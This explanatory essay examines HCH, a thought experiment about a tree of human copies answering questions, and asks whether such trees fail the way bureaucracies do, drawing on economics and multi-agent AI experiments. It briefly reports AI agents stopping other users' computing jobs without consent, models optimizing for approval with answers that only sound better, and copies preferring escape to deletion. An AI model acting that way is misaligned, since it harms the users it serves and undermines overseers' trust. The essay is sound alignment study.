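# Bureaucratic failures and lost purposes in HCH, a hierarchy of question-answering human copies

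## What HCH is and why it is compared to a bureaucracy

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person has to answer a hard question and can ask many copies of themselves for help. The person splits the question and gives each part to a copy. Each copy can split its part again and give the pieces to further copies. The copies pass their answers back up until the person at the top can answer the original question.

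HCH's tree of human copies resembles the organization chart of a very large office, and some critics expect it to fail as large offices do, with people working hard on tasks whose purpose they never learned and those at the top making decisions from summaries. Defenders answer that an office staffed by copies of one person would lack many of the things that make offices fail. The dispute matters in practice because researchers have proposed training powerful AI systems to give the answers such a tree would give.

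### Hugh and his machine

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. This definition is deliberately circular. The Hugh whose answer the machine gives can ask the machine his own questions, and the replies he gets are those of yet another Hugh with a machine.

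The circle unrolls into a tree. Each node is one copy of Hugh working on one question. Its parent is the copy who asked the question, and its children are the copies who receive its subquestions.

Nothing in the definition makes the tree stop. Richard Kennaway, commenting under Christiano's post, pointed out that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same, and so will the next one. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that a Hugh who passes questions on unchanged creates an infinite tower of copies that never do any work. Vaniver proposed instead that Hugh answer whatever he can himself and split only the questions that are too complicated for him. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it with three lemmas, and ask for each of them. The copy with the first lemma might need three smaller results, and the copy with the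 first of those might see the proof and write it down. A copy who makes no progress can report that too.

Kennaway then made the condition more precise by requiring Hugh to ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, so that no chain of questions can keep shrinking forever. Whether the tree ends therefore depends on Hugh following this rule.

If the questions don't shrink, many different patterns of answers might satisfy the definition, as a commenter called cousin_it observed. This is a worse problem than endless delegation. Suppose there were a "universal answer" so compelling that anyone who read it would return the same text. A tree in which every node returns that text would satisfy the definition, because each copy does what Hugh would do on receiving it. Christiano agreed, and added that anyone who found such a bad solution would have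 to work to rule it out.

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains that the clock stops for a node whenever it sends out a subquestion and starts again when the reply comes back, so every answer seems to the node to arrive at once. If Hugh had to wait while his copies worked, the whole tree would have to finish within his own working day, and he would gain little by asking.

### Weak and strong HCH

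HCH is a family of trees, each defined by who the person is, how long each copy may work, and how many subquestions it may ask. Discussions of HCH have set the working time at fifteen minutes, an hour, or a day. The choice of person matters a good deal, since Christiano is hopeful about HCH only when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". The ideal tree is infinitely deep, but any finite version has a bottom level, where the copies must answer without help.

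In weak HCH, the copies exchange only questions, which go down the tree, and answers, which come back up. Each child is a fresh copy who knows what Hugh knew at the start, plus the words of the question. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that studied this kind of divided work, describes a node's workspace as a page with the question at the top, the subquestions asked so far and their answers in the middle, and a space for the reply. In its example, the question is 351 × 5019. The node asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950, then has another copy add those two figures and one more 5019, which makes 1,761,669. The copy who multiplied by 300 didn't need to know what the result was for, and didn't know.

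In strong HCH the copies can also communicate directly and share memory. A parent can ask a follow-up question of a node that has already replied. Messages can contain pointers, which are references that a node may open or pass along unopened. In Ought's example, a parent asks "What is [300] * [5019]?" and the child sees two numbered placeholders instead of the figures. Pointers let a person with fifteen minutes handle a list of a million items by passing around references to its parts. A pointer can also lead to the parent's own question, so a confused child can look up why the parent is asking. Most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, while Christiano came to use the name for the strong one, so a fair amount of argument about HCH has been between people who meant different versions.

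### What the tree is for

Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what Hugh would conclude if he could think about a question for far longer than he can. HCH is attractive for AI because such a system would keep a person's judgment while exceeding that person's ability. Nobody can build the ideal tree, but a training process might approximate it.

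The process is called iterated amplification. Ordinary training needs somebody who can demonstrate the right output or at least recognize it, and for a question of economic policy there may be no such person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building the training signal in steps. In the amplification step, a person answers questions with several copies of the current model as assistants. In the distillation step, the model learns to predict the team's answers. The person then gets the improved model as an assistant, and the cycle repeats. Each round adds about one level to the tree that the model is imitating. If all goes well, the result approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

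Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the limit of this training when the model learns purely by imitation. Training would reach that limit only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. According to Hubinger, the hope for safety is based on the tree at this limit containing only humans, whose conduct the designers can choose and shape.

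The finished model need not contain a tree. It may reach the same answers by a different route, and Christiano and colleagues regard the hierarchy as scaffolding to be discarded after training. But the model learns from the hierarchy's answers, so if those tend to miss the point of the question, the model learns to give answers that miss it too.

HCH depends on factored cognition, the idea that a hard thinking task can be solved by breaking it into small parts, each solvable without knowing the whole. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the hypothesis that every question splits into easier questions whose answers settle it, and that the splitting eventually reaches questions a smart person can answer in about fifteen minutes. Christiano and colleagues had some early success with five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model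 learned almost as quickly as one that received the correct answers directly. However, a hand-written program did all the splitting, and they said clearly that the result gives no evidence on whether people can split real questions. Later experiments with human participants tried to find out. More recent work has tended not to rely on people to do the splitting. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) takes the view that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong model to do it instead.

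### Max-HCH

In HCH a child answers as Hugh would. Christiano's post also defines a variant, max-HCH, in which a learning algorithm looks for the answer the parent will rate highest. The parent is still a human and can consult max-HCH while evaluating the answer.

This is appealing because an algorithm that searches for answers Hugh will rate highly can find ones he would never have thought of, whereas an imitation of Hugh offers only the ideas he would have had. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably make full use of its underlying algorithm and that a version built on predicting Hugh probably couldn't. Hubinger found that training a closely related scheme, approval-based amplification, leads to a different tree from HCH, in which humans alternate with models that each optimize for a human's approval. Such models might produce better ideas than any person could, but they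 might also produce ideas that only sound better.

The comparison with an office is quite different for max-HCH, because its answers come from something that optimizes for a high score. Max-HCH therefore can't be defended, as HCH might be, by saying that everyone in the tree is the same well-meaning person.

### One question, three levels

It helps to follow a question down. Christiano and colleagues worked through the comparison of two designs for a public transit system, which they split into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into matters such as bottlenecks, construction costs and interest rates. Here is a smaller invented case of the same sort. Hugh advises a city council, each node may ask three subquestions, and there are three levels, which makes thirteen nodes in all. Every copy can consult the city's records. Only one branch appears in full:

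- How should the city cut traffic deaths, with $20 million a year to spend?
  - Who dies in traffic here, and where?
  - Which street changes would make the roads safest for $20 million a year?
    - Which junctions have the most crashes?
    - What does it cost to rebuild a junction?
    - By how much does rebuilding a junction reduce crashes?
  - What have similar cities tried, and did it work?

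The Hugh at the root of the tree knows why the council asked. Perhaps a child died on a suburban road last winter and the council has promised the parents it will act. He also knows what the council would refuse to do. He will see three answers from copies of himself, each as long as the copy writing it thought it should be.

The copy who gets the question about street changes sees only that sentence. He knows everything Hugh knew before the council's question arrived, so he can guess at the background, but his question contains the word "safest", not "deaths". He doesn't know that two other copies are working on the same problem, or what they are finding. He decides to start with junctions.

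One level further down, a copy receives the question "Which junctions have the most crashes?" He counts the crashes in the records and sends back a ranked list of ten junctions. His question doesn't mention money, deaths or any plan to rebuild. The records may well show that most crashes at the first junction on his list only dented bumpers in slow traffic, while pedestrians are dying on a fast road with few crashes. He might mention this, but he was only asked for a ranking, and his ranking is correct.

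His parent now has the list, a cost of $2 million per junction and an estimate that rebuilding prevents a third of crashes. Without seeing the records behind the list, he multiplies the figures and recommends rebuilding all ten junctions. The root then receives a costed plan, and whether he notices the problem depends on the neighboring branch. If the copy who studied who dies and where reports that the deaths happen on suburban roads, the two answers will conflict and Hugh can ask again.

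Strong HCH gives more chances to catch the mistake. The copy counting crashes could follow a pointer to the council's question and see the word "deaths", or his parent could return to him and ask how many of those crashes killed someone. In weak HCH the parent can still ask about fatal crashes, but a new copy has to answer from scratch. In max-HCH the parent would get back whichever list he would rate most highly.

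### How big a tree, and how clever

A tree of thirteen nodes is the size of a small committee, but a tree can be much larger. If each node asks ten subquestions and there are ten levels, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1 billion nodes, or about 1.1 billion. At one day per node, that is about three million years of thinking. About nine in ten nodes are on the bottom level, where each copy has a day to answer its question and cannot ask subquestions. The root also has one day, and it has ten answers to read.

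These figures come from a question cousin_it asked Christiano about the hardest problem such a tree could solve. Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but that the tree might be in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the nodes can use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. In response, cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus and asked what the people at each level of the tree would be doing with their day, but the thread contains no reply.

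The exchange settles very little, because Christiano was giving a guess, and it applies to the strong version. But the doubt behind cousin_it's question is hard to dismiss. Nobody in the tree has more than a day to learn anything, including the person at the top, who must somehow use answers written in terms of a theory he has never studied.

Some defenders think ten levels is too few to imagine. If every node asks just two subquestions, a tree with a hundred levels has about 10<sup>30</sup> nodes. Each round of training adds roughly one level, so about a hundred rounds might in principle approximate such a tree. With that many copies, Hugh could try nearly every approach to a problem and discard the failures, which is not how any person or office works.

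### The infinite bureaucracy

Christiano and colleagues made the comparison with human organizations before the critics did. They wrote that getting several copies of a model to outperform one copy is analogous to organizing a team of people to outperform an individual, and they were encouraged that teams often do. They thought the copies would have the easier task because the collaboration can be very wasteful as long as it helps a little, the work can be done one piece at a time, and there are no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage.

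Critics use the same comparison to argue against HCH. They call it "the infinite bureaucracy" and expect it to fail in the ways real bureaucracies fail, for the same underlying reasons. Supporters of the research program also recognize the problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, concedes that when a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the last one is likely to end up with an extremely distorted version of what the first person cared about. It proposes training assistants to be very cautious and to check back whenever they are unsure what their principal would approve of.

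HCH does differ from any office that has ever existed, and people disagree about how much of an office's trouble would disappear if everyone in it shared the same values. The main differences are these:

- Every node is the same person, with the same values, knowledge and habits of speech.
- Labor is free. In the ideal tree another thousand copies cost nothing, and nobody waits for them.
- Nobody has a career. There are no salaries, promotions or dismissals, and no department whose budget needs protecting.
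- There are no outside politics: no voters, suppliers or newspapers put pressure on a node in the middle of the tree.
- Working lives are very short. A copy exists for an hour or a day, and in weak HCH whatever it learned and left out of its answer is gone.

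## Whether copies of one person share incentives

Two copies of Hugh can have opposed interests even when their values are identical. It is therefore less safe than it looks to infer that every node in the tree should want what Hugh wants because every node is Hugh. Much of the optimism about HCH depends on this inference, because economists blame much of what goes wrong in firms on people wanting different things. Even copies who agree about everything can fail to act together when each knows only part of the situation.

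### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the person who assigns a job the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when the two want different things and the principal can't observe everything the agent knows or does. Suppose the council in the traffic example hires an engineering firm instead of asking Hugh, and pays it a fee for each junction it rebuilds. The engineers may know that pedestrians are dying on the suburban roads, but the council doesn't, and the firm would lose money by telling the council. The council could pay for an inspector or tie the fee to the number of deaths. But deaths also depend on weather and luck, so the firm would want extra pay for taking on that risk.

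*Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) argues that people fail to act together either because they don't want to or because they don't know how. The FBI is one of its examples of people who don't want to. A field agent can spend the day on the cases assigned to him or help colleagues look for patterns across everybody's cases. Employers find it easier to measure and reward individual work, so people drift toward it. The FBI gave its agents considerable independence, which worked well against ordinary crime, but Garicano and Rayo hold that this independence also led to the intelligence failure before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

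A copy of Hugh earns no fee and has no cases credited to him. If that removes the unwillingness, ignorance is the only remaining cause of failure.

### Dai's argument and its ancestors

Companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would have the same values, so they could "just ask each other to honestly tell them whatever information they need".

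Dai's example was a monopoly. A seller who knew the most each customer would pay could charge each of them a penny less, and every worthwhile sale would go through. Customers won't reveal that figure because doing so would raise their price, so the seller sets one high price for everybody, and some people go without a product that they value at more than it costs to make. These sales are lost because customers would be worse off telling the truth, not because anyone is stupid or short of time. Copies that share one set of values don't have this reason to hide information from each other.

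Dai applied the same reasoning to HCH in a 2022 online discussion with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects HCH to fail in the ways companies fail. Dai argued that the economic theories of why firms exist and why markets waste resources all depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the waste would disappear from the models, and they would no longer explain why large hierarchical firms exist. If Dai is right, critics can't simply assume that HCH would fail the way offices do, because almost all their experience of offices comes from places where people's interests differed.

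The idea is older than Dai's post. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software detailed enough to behave as a particular person's brain would. An owner could test one such emulation's loyalties thoroughly, save it, and make billions of copies that started out with the same loyalties. Experience might change a copy's values, so Shulman suggested deleting each copy after a short period of work and starting a fresh one from the saved state. Weak HCH works much like this, because every child is a fresh Hugh. A reader commenting on Dai's post quoted a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that makes a similar point about the parts of an AI system. These parts need not have preferences of their own, so the system could avoid a sizeable share of the inefficiency that agency problems cause in human enterprises.

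Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 discussion that a bureaucracy of identical agents would have less politics even if each agent had the full set of human desires. He also pointed out that an office has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but if all the workers are one model, the designers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will know it. Garicano and Rayo describe mergers that went badly because the two firms' staff used incompatible codes, but copies of Hugh would at least understand each other's shorthand.

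In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". He argued that many other things affect coordination, and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He also thought uniformity would have drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Dai asked Hanson what the other factors were, but got no answer.

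Economists have studied some of them. In *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, Garicano and Prat (2011) describe two branches of their field. One, which fits Dai's description, studies how to motivate people whose objectives diverge. The other assumes that everyone shares a purpose and studies what still goes wrong because talking, reading and thinking take time. Garicano and Prat call this second branch less developed, but its models would pass Dai's test because they don't rely on a conflict of interest.

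Shah had raised the same difficulty from experience in a 2019 reply to Dai's post. Shah wrote that large companies were hard to work in because the company's plan, so far as there was one, was too large and complicated for an employee to understand, not because goals differed. Explaining the whole plan might not be worth the effort. Dai proposed calling such losses "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and expected them to be much smaller than principal-agent costs. By the end of the exchange Shah agreed that principal-agent costs were probably larger, though neither of them offered a measurement.

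### Identical values and opposed interests

Copies with the same values can still want different outcomes, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Some values are what philosophers call indexical, which means that their meaning depends on who holds them, as the meaning of "I" and "here" depends on who is speaking. Hugh and his copy want the same thing if both want malaria eradicated, but if each wants to be comfortable himself, they may compete for one armchair, even though their brains are identical. Wanting the council to adopt "my answer" is also indexical. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post pointed out that if every emulation holds that the individual comes first, their agreement on this gives them hardly any advantage as a group.

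Shulman defines a superorganism by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and says that self-concerned copies would rather escape than be deleted. People differ on whether a copy's survival counts as their own. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, slightly more than a third leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, and nearly as many leaned toward the view that the person dies. The survey question also concerns a successor, whereas Hugh's siblings in the tree exist alongside him, and he might care about them much less than about a future self.

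In exact HCH, a selfish Hugh would have few chances to do harm. He works for an hour or a day, he isn't paid, and his answers can't earn him a longer life unless somebody offers him one. But he can still put in little effort. A copy on the bottom level, with a dull question and perhaps a billion colleagues, may well decide that nobody will miss a careful answer. Wentworth expected most of the copies in a tree of Wentworths to refuse to take part. Shah imagined a coalition of Shahs doing far better than a single Shah, provided they had time to get used to working together. These are only two people's guesses about themselves. Wentworth suspected that most people believe an office of their own copies would run well, and that most of them are wrong, because real bureaucracies already consist of fairly ordinary people.

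A more ordinary worry is that an exact copy of Hugh would share his habits. Wentworth pointed out that people tend to keep quiet about evidence against an answer they have given, avoid tests they expect it to fail, and blame a mistake on someone else's part of the work. People may learn these habits in offices where the habits help them, but they don't calculate the benefit each time. So a copy of Hugh with no career to protect may still defend his list of junctions, at least in strong HCH, where a parent can come back and question him about it.

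A weaker version of Dai's argument still holds. The designers choose whom to copy, so they could look for someone unusually frank and indifferent to credit. They could also tell that person that nothing depends on looking good. Staffing a whole company with such people would be much harder.

### Children built to please

Max-HCH differs because its answers come from an algorithm that optimizes for a high rating. The parent wants a true and useful answer but can judge only what he sees, so this is a standard principal-agent problem.

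Actual training may fall in between. Shah imagined each worker in the bureaucracy as an AI system with roughly human competence that tries to do its task, without a person's other wants. Developers might train such a system to imitate people doing the task, or reward it according to a model of what people prefer. With imitation, the worker picks up both Hugh's values and his bad habits. Rewards could remove some of those habits, but would bring the training closer to max-HCH. Shah thought producing such a worker was the hard part, and treated it as a separate problem from whether a bureaucracy of them would function.

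### What happens when copies get different clients

Nobody can run this experiment on copies of a person, but it's easy to run on copies of a language model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent, the coordinator, that served all the users. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where the users shared one resource. The agents in a team ran on the same model, so they were copies that differed only in which user they served.

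In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

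The teams also did worse at ordering food and booking trips for a group. When one user had a special request, such as only a side dish, the coordinator honored it about twice as often as teams that could talk. How the agents treated each other depended a good deal on the model. In the computing budget task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

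Copies of one model did worse as a group when they served different clients, as one would expect if a copy's interests come from its role. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the coordinator both serves everyone and reads every request itself. The repairs that Paliskara and colleagues tried suggest that the reading matters a lot. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The researchers repeated failed runs, keeping the agents' separate clients but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these runs came out right, compared with 46 percent when they repeated the runs unchanged.

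In a simulated clinic, each agent tried to get its own patient an urgent appointment. Adding three instructions about booking promptly and using information from other callers raised Opus 5 teams' scores from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. On the computing budget task, the improvement came from adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to create as much total value as possible. That looks more like supplying a missing common goal. Separate interests therefore probably explain some of the gap, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

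Hugh's copies have separate questions, which divides them less than having separate clients would. The copy who studies street changes doesn't represent the road builders, but he may come to treat street changes as the part that matters. If three branches each write a plan for the same $20 million, the root has to coordinate the plans alone.

Games give a rougher indication of how models treat their own copies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes ten games in which players can cooperate or act in their own interest. Several are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In a comparison of 16 models, most cooperated with copies of themselves at least about as much as with other models. That is mildly encouraging for HCH, though it needn't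 mean that models treat their copies specially. The more cooperative models in the study cooperated fully with a partner that always cooperated and far less with one that always defected, so a model like that will cooperate with its copy simply because the copy is cooperative too.

### Two coins

Suppose the copies do want exactly the same outcome. Economists call such a group a team. Radner (2018), writing in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams from the 1950s on. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered it particularly suitable for analyzing large organizations, including centrally planned economies.

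In the model, the world is in some state *x*. Member *i* sees only a signal *y<sub>i</sub>*, which depends on *x*, and chooses an action *a<sub>i</sub>* by a rule based on that signal. Every member then receives the same payoff, *w*(*x*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *a<sub>n</sub>*). The problem is to find the rules that maximize the expected payoff. Because no member has a private reward, any shortfall has to come from what the members don't know.

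About the smallest case that shows a shortfall has two copies of Hugh in separate rooms, each seeing one fair coin. To succeed, both must choose A if both coins show heads, and both must choose B otherwise. They can agree on rules beforehand, but they can't talk once they have seen the coins. Two obvious plans are to always choose B, or to choose A on heads and B on tails.

| Coins | Correct choice for both | Both always choose B | Each follows his own coin |
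|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | A | Fail | Succeed |
| Heads, tails | B | Succeed | Fail |
| Tails, heads | B | Succeed | Fail |
| Tails, tails | B | Succeed | Succeed |
| Chance of success | | 3/4 | 1/2 |

No plan succeeds more than 3/4 of the time. To succeed when both coins show heads, each copy must choose A whenever he sees heads. But then they fail whenever the coins differ, because the one who sees heads chooses A when he should choose B, so they can succeed in only two of the four cases. A plan that fails when both coins show heads can succeed in the other three cases. Flipping extra coins to decide doesn't help, because it only averages over the plans already counted.

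If each copy can tell the other what his coin shows, one bit apiece, they succeed every time. Both messages are necessary. If only one copy sends a message, he still doesn't know what the other's coin shows and has to guess when his own shows heads, so their best chance of success is still 3/4.

The example also suggests that copies might be good at switching to a better plan together. Suppose both follow their own coins and win half the time. Neither can do better by changing his rule alone, so two strangers might stay where they are. Garicano and Prat note that in the best plan no member can do better by changing alone, but that a plan can meet this condition without being the best. Two Hughs who know that they reason alike could both work out that they should switch to B. Being copies may well raise their chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, but it can't make winning certain, because for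 that each needs to learn something the other saw.

Siblings in weak HCH can't send each other messages. Their parent can ask both what their coins show and then make the decision himself, which takes almost no effort with two coins. In the traffic example, the copy with the crash records and the copy who knows where people die also hold separate information, but each has thousands of records, and neither knows which line the other would want to see. Team theory as Garicano and Prat present it compares what different arrangements of information would achieve and leaves out the effort they require. In the theory, more accurate information can never hurt a team because a member is free to ignore it, but a Hugh with fifteen minutes has to spend time reading it before he can ignore it.

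### When copies need to differ

Perfect copying also creates a coordination problem. Garicano and Prat describe a 2002 result of Prat's on when a team should consist of people who see the world alike. It should if the members' actions reinforce each other, so that a shared mistake does less damage than a mismatch. If their actions can substitute for each other, as when several people search for one good idea, a mixed team is better. They mention armies, which send their officers to the same schools, and innovative businesses, which like to hire people who differ. A tree of Hughs is an extreme version of the army, so its parts should fit together unusually well, but if Hugh asks three copies for a fresh approach, they may all give him the same one.

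Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a problem of this type on copies of a language model that shared a goal (*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*). Four copies each decided, without communicating, whether to participate in an activity. The group's loss was the square of the difference between the share that participated and one third, so the best outcome was for exactly one copy to participate. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier unrelated to the task, but GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it to decide, and tended to participate if the number was low.

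This worked when each copy had its own identifier. The average loss was between 0.041 and 0.051, slightly lower than the 0.056 that independent random choices would give. When the four copies shared an identifier, they all made the same choice in about nine groups out of ten. The loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, which is worse than if nobody had ever participated (0.111). The researchers then told the copies to choose randomly and independently, but more than 60 percent of the groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

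*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by the same researchers, reports a related failure. Nine agents running on the same model each had a job to send to one of two servers. One server could handle six jobs and the other could handle two, so at most eight of the nine jobs could be finished. All the agents then learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose that server, and only six jobs were finished.

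Each of these agents was working for itself, but selfishness doesn't explain the result. With the eight others at the large server, an agent had a two-in-three chance of a place there and would have been certain of one at the small server. The agents didn't know how many were competing, but telling them didn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the large server every time, whether or not they were told. Adding a random number to the prompt, without explanation, did help with two of the models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 when each agent had a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine had the same one.

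This seems fairly easy to fix in HCH, provided Hugh remembers to do it. Nodes usually have different questions, so their inputs already differ. A parent who wants three independent attempts at one question can number the copies and tell each where to start. The copies will still share Hugh's blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

### Whether allies need prices

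The dispute between Dai and Wentworth eventually centered on credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a joint effort produced the result. Dai thought this was hard in companies largely because everybody has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, while Wentworth thought it would be about as hard without that incentive. Wentworth had worked at startups of around twenty people who mostly seemed to want the same thing but still had many coordination problems. On this view, prices are useful mainly because people can learn from them how much others need what they are using. Even someone who wishes everyone else well needs that information.

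Ben Pace, who joined the discussion, gave an example from a group house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough, so they replaced the rules with a "microcovid tax". A microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Anyone could do as they liked if they added up their microcovids and paid the house a dollar for each. The housemates set the rate by estimating what an infection would cost all of them together. Although everyone trusted the others to report honestly and nobody was punished for a mistake, the tax saved a great deal of arguing, because each person could now see how much a dinner out would cost the others. Pace had seen colleagues name prices for the same reason. Someone asked to stay late for a meeting might name a surprisingly high price, and the asker would learn of a burden they hadn't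 considered.

The gap in economics here is probably smaller than Wentworth thought. He pointed out that economists usually explain prices with agents who have different goals, but Radner lists market-like mechanisms among the things the theory of teams can analyze. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a team in which one manager distributes resources among many processes, while the manager of each process makes local decisions that may depend on local information alone. In machine learning, too, credit can be hard to assign even when no one is trying to take more than their share. Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* describes what can happen when several AI agents train together on one task. An agent that starts to learn a useful new skill may get in the others' way at first, which lowers the group's reward, so the agent learns to stop trying.

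Dai granted that a price can save work among allies, but answered that extra work isn't necessarily a problem for HCH, which has an unlimited supply of free labor. The copies can investigate in detail what everyone else would lose from each choice. Conflicting values seemed to Dai a different sort of obstacle, because people who gain by misreporting their costs will distort the prices too. Dai was skeptical of HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know why shared values and free labor together wouldn't be enough.

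The two-coin example suggests part of the answer. Adding a thousand copies who can't see both coins leaves the chance of success at 3/4. Getting both facts to whoever makes the decision would help, but in HCH that person is a parent with perhaps a day and ten answers to read. However many careful estimates the extra copies produce, the parent has no more time to take them in.

That gives Hugh a reason to want something like prices even in a tree where nobody is selfish. If every branch of the traffic question reported deaths prevented per million dollars, the root could compare junctions with street lighting without studying either. But the copy who ranked the junctions counted crashes. His figures would have been useful only if someone had told him the right unit before he began.

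## Dividing the problem: why good boundaries are scarce

Before Hugh can ask for figures in the right unit, he has to decide what to ask about. Every parent in the tree who can't answer a question alone has to divide it before he has learned much about it. Companies make the same choice when they set up departments, but they can take years over it and reorganize if it goes badly. Hugh has a day at most, and he can ask new questions after reading the first answers only if something in them shows him that he divided the question badly.

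### Strong links and weak links

Herbert Simon, an economist who studied both organizations and human problem solving, gave the classic account of a good boundary in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls insulate it perfectly from the weather. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions between cubicles within each room hardly insulate at all. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at one temperature.

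Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through an overall figure such as their average temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough. HCH relies on something similar. A parent reads one short answer from each child, which is enough only if the details inside one branch don't matter to the others.

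Simon described the building with a table of numbers, *r<sub>ij</sub>*, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The number is large if the two share a partition within a room, small if a wall between rooms separates them, and zero if they don't touch. If you list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal.

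The same kind of table works for decisions. Suppose Hugh's plan for the council involves rebuilding junctions, timing their signals, setting a speed limit on the suburban roads and putting crossings there. The design of a junction and the timing of its signals depend heavily on each other, since a roundabout needs no signals. So do the suburban speed limit and the crossings, since a painted crossing may be enough at 20 miles an hour but useless at 45. The other links are weak. For instance, slower suburban roads might push a little more traffic through the junctions.

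| | Junction design | Signal timing | Speed limit | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction design | | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Signal timing | Strong | | Weak | Weak |
| Speed limit | Weak | Weak | | Strong |
| Crossings | Weak | Weak | Strong | |

If Hugh divides the problem by place, one child gets the junctions with their signals and the other gets the suburban roads. Each can settle his own pair of decisions and report how much they cost and how many deaths they prevent.

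Dividing the problem by type of work puts both strong links between the children, though it looks just as tidy and a city might well arrange its departments that way. One child gets the construction (junctions and crossings), and the other gets the signals and the speed limit. The construction copy needs to know the speed limit to choose a crossing, and his sibling needs to know the crossing to choose a speed limit. Two city departments would have to talk constantly to settle this. Siblings in weak HCH can't talk, so each has to guess or cover every case. With ten possible signal timings and ten possible speed limits, the construction copy would have to report the best construction for each of a hundred combinations, and his parent would have to read them all.

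The $20 million doesn't fit into either block, because every decision uses some of it. Simon noticed a similar exception in the economy, where most industries have strong links to only a few others but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them. Hugh can manage one such link himself if his children report what each extra million would buy, but with a dozen such links he would be back to solving the whole problem alone.

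A problem can also have obvious parts and still be impossible to divide. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. Ten copies of Hugh with one dial each could quickly open the clicking safe, but if the safe were silent, none of them could tell whether his own dial was right. A good division therefore needs something like the click, so that each child can tell when he has finished his part without seeing the others.

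Hugh doesn't need a good cut if he can list the possible answers and recognize the right one, because he can have a different copy check each answer. The silent safe has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, fewer than the number of copies in the hundred-level tree, so he could give each combination to a different copy and wait for one to report an open door.

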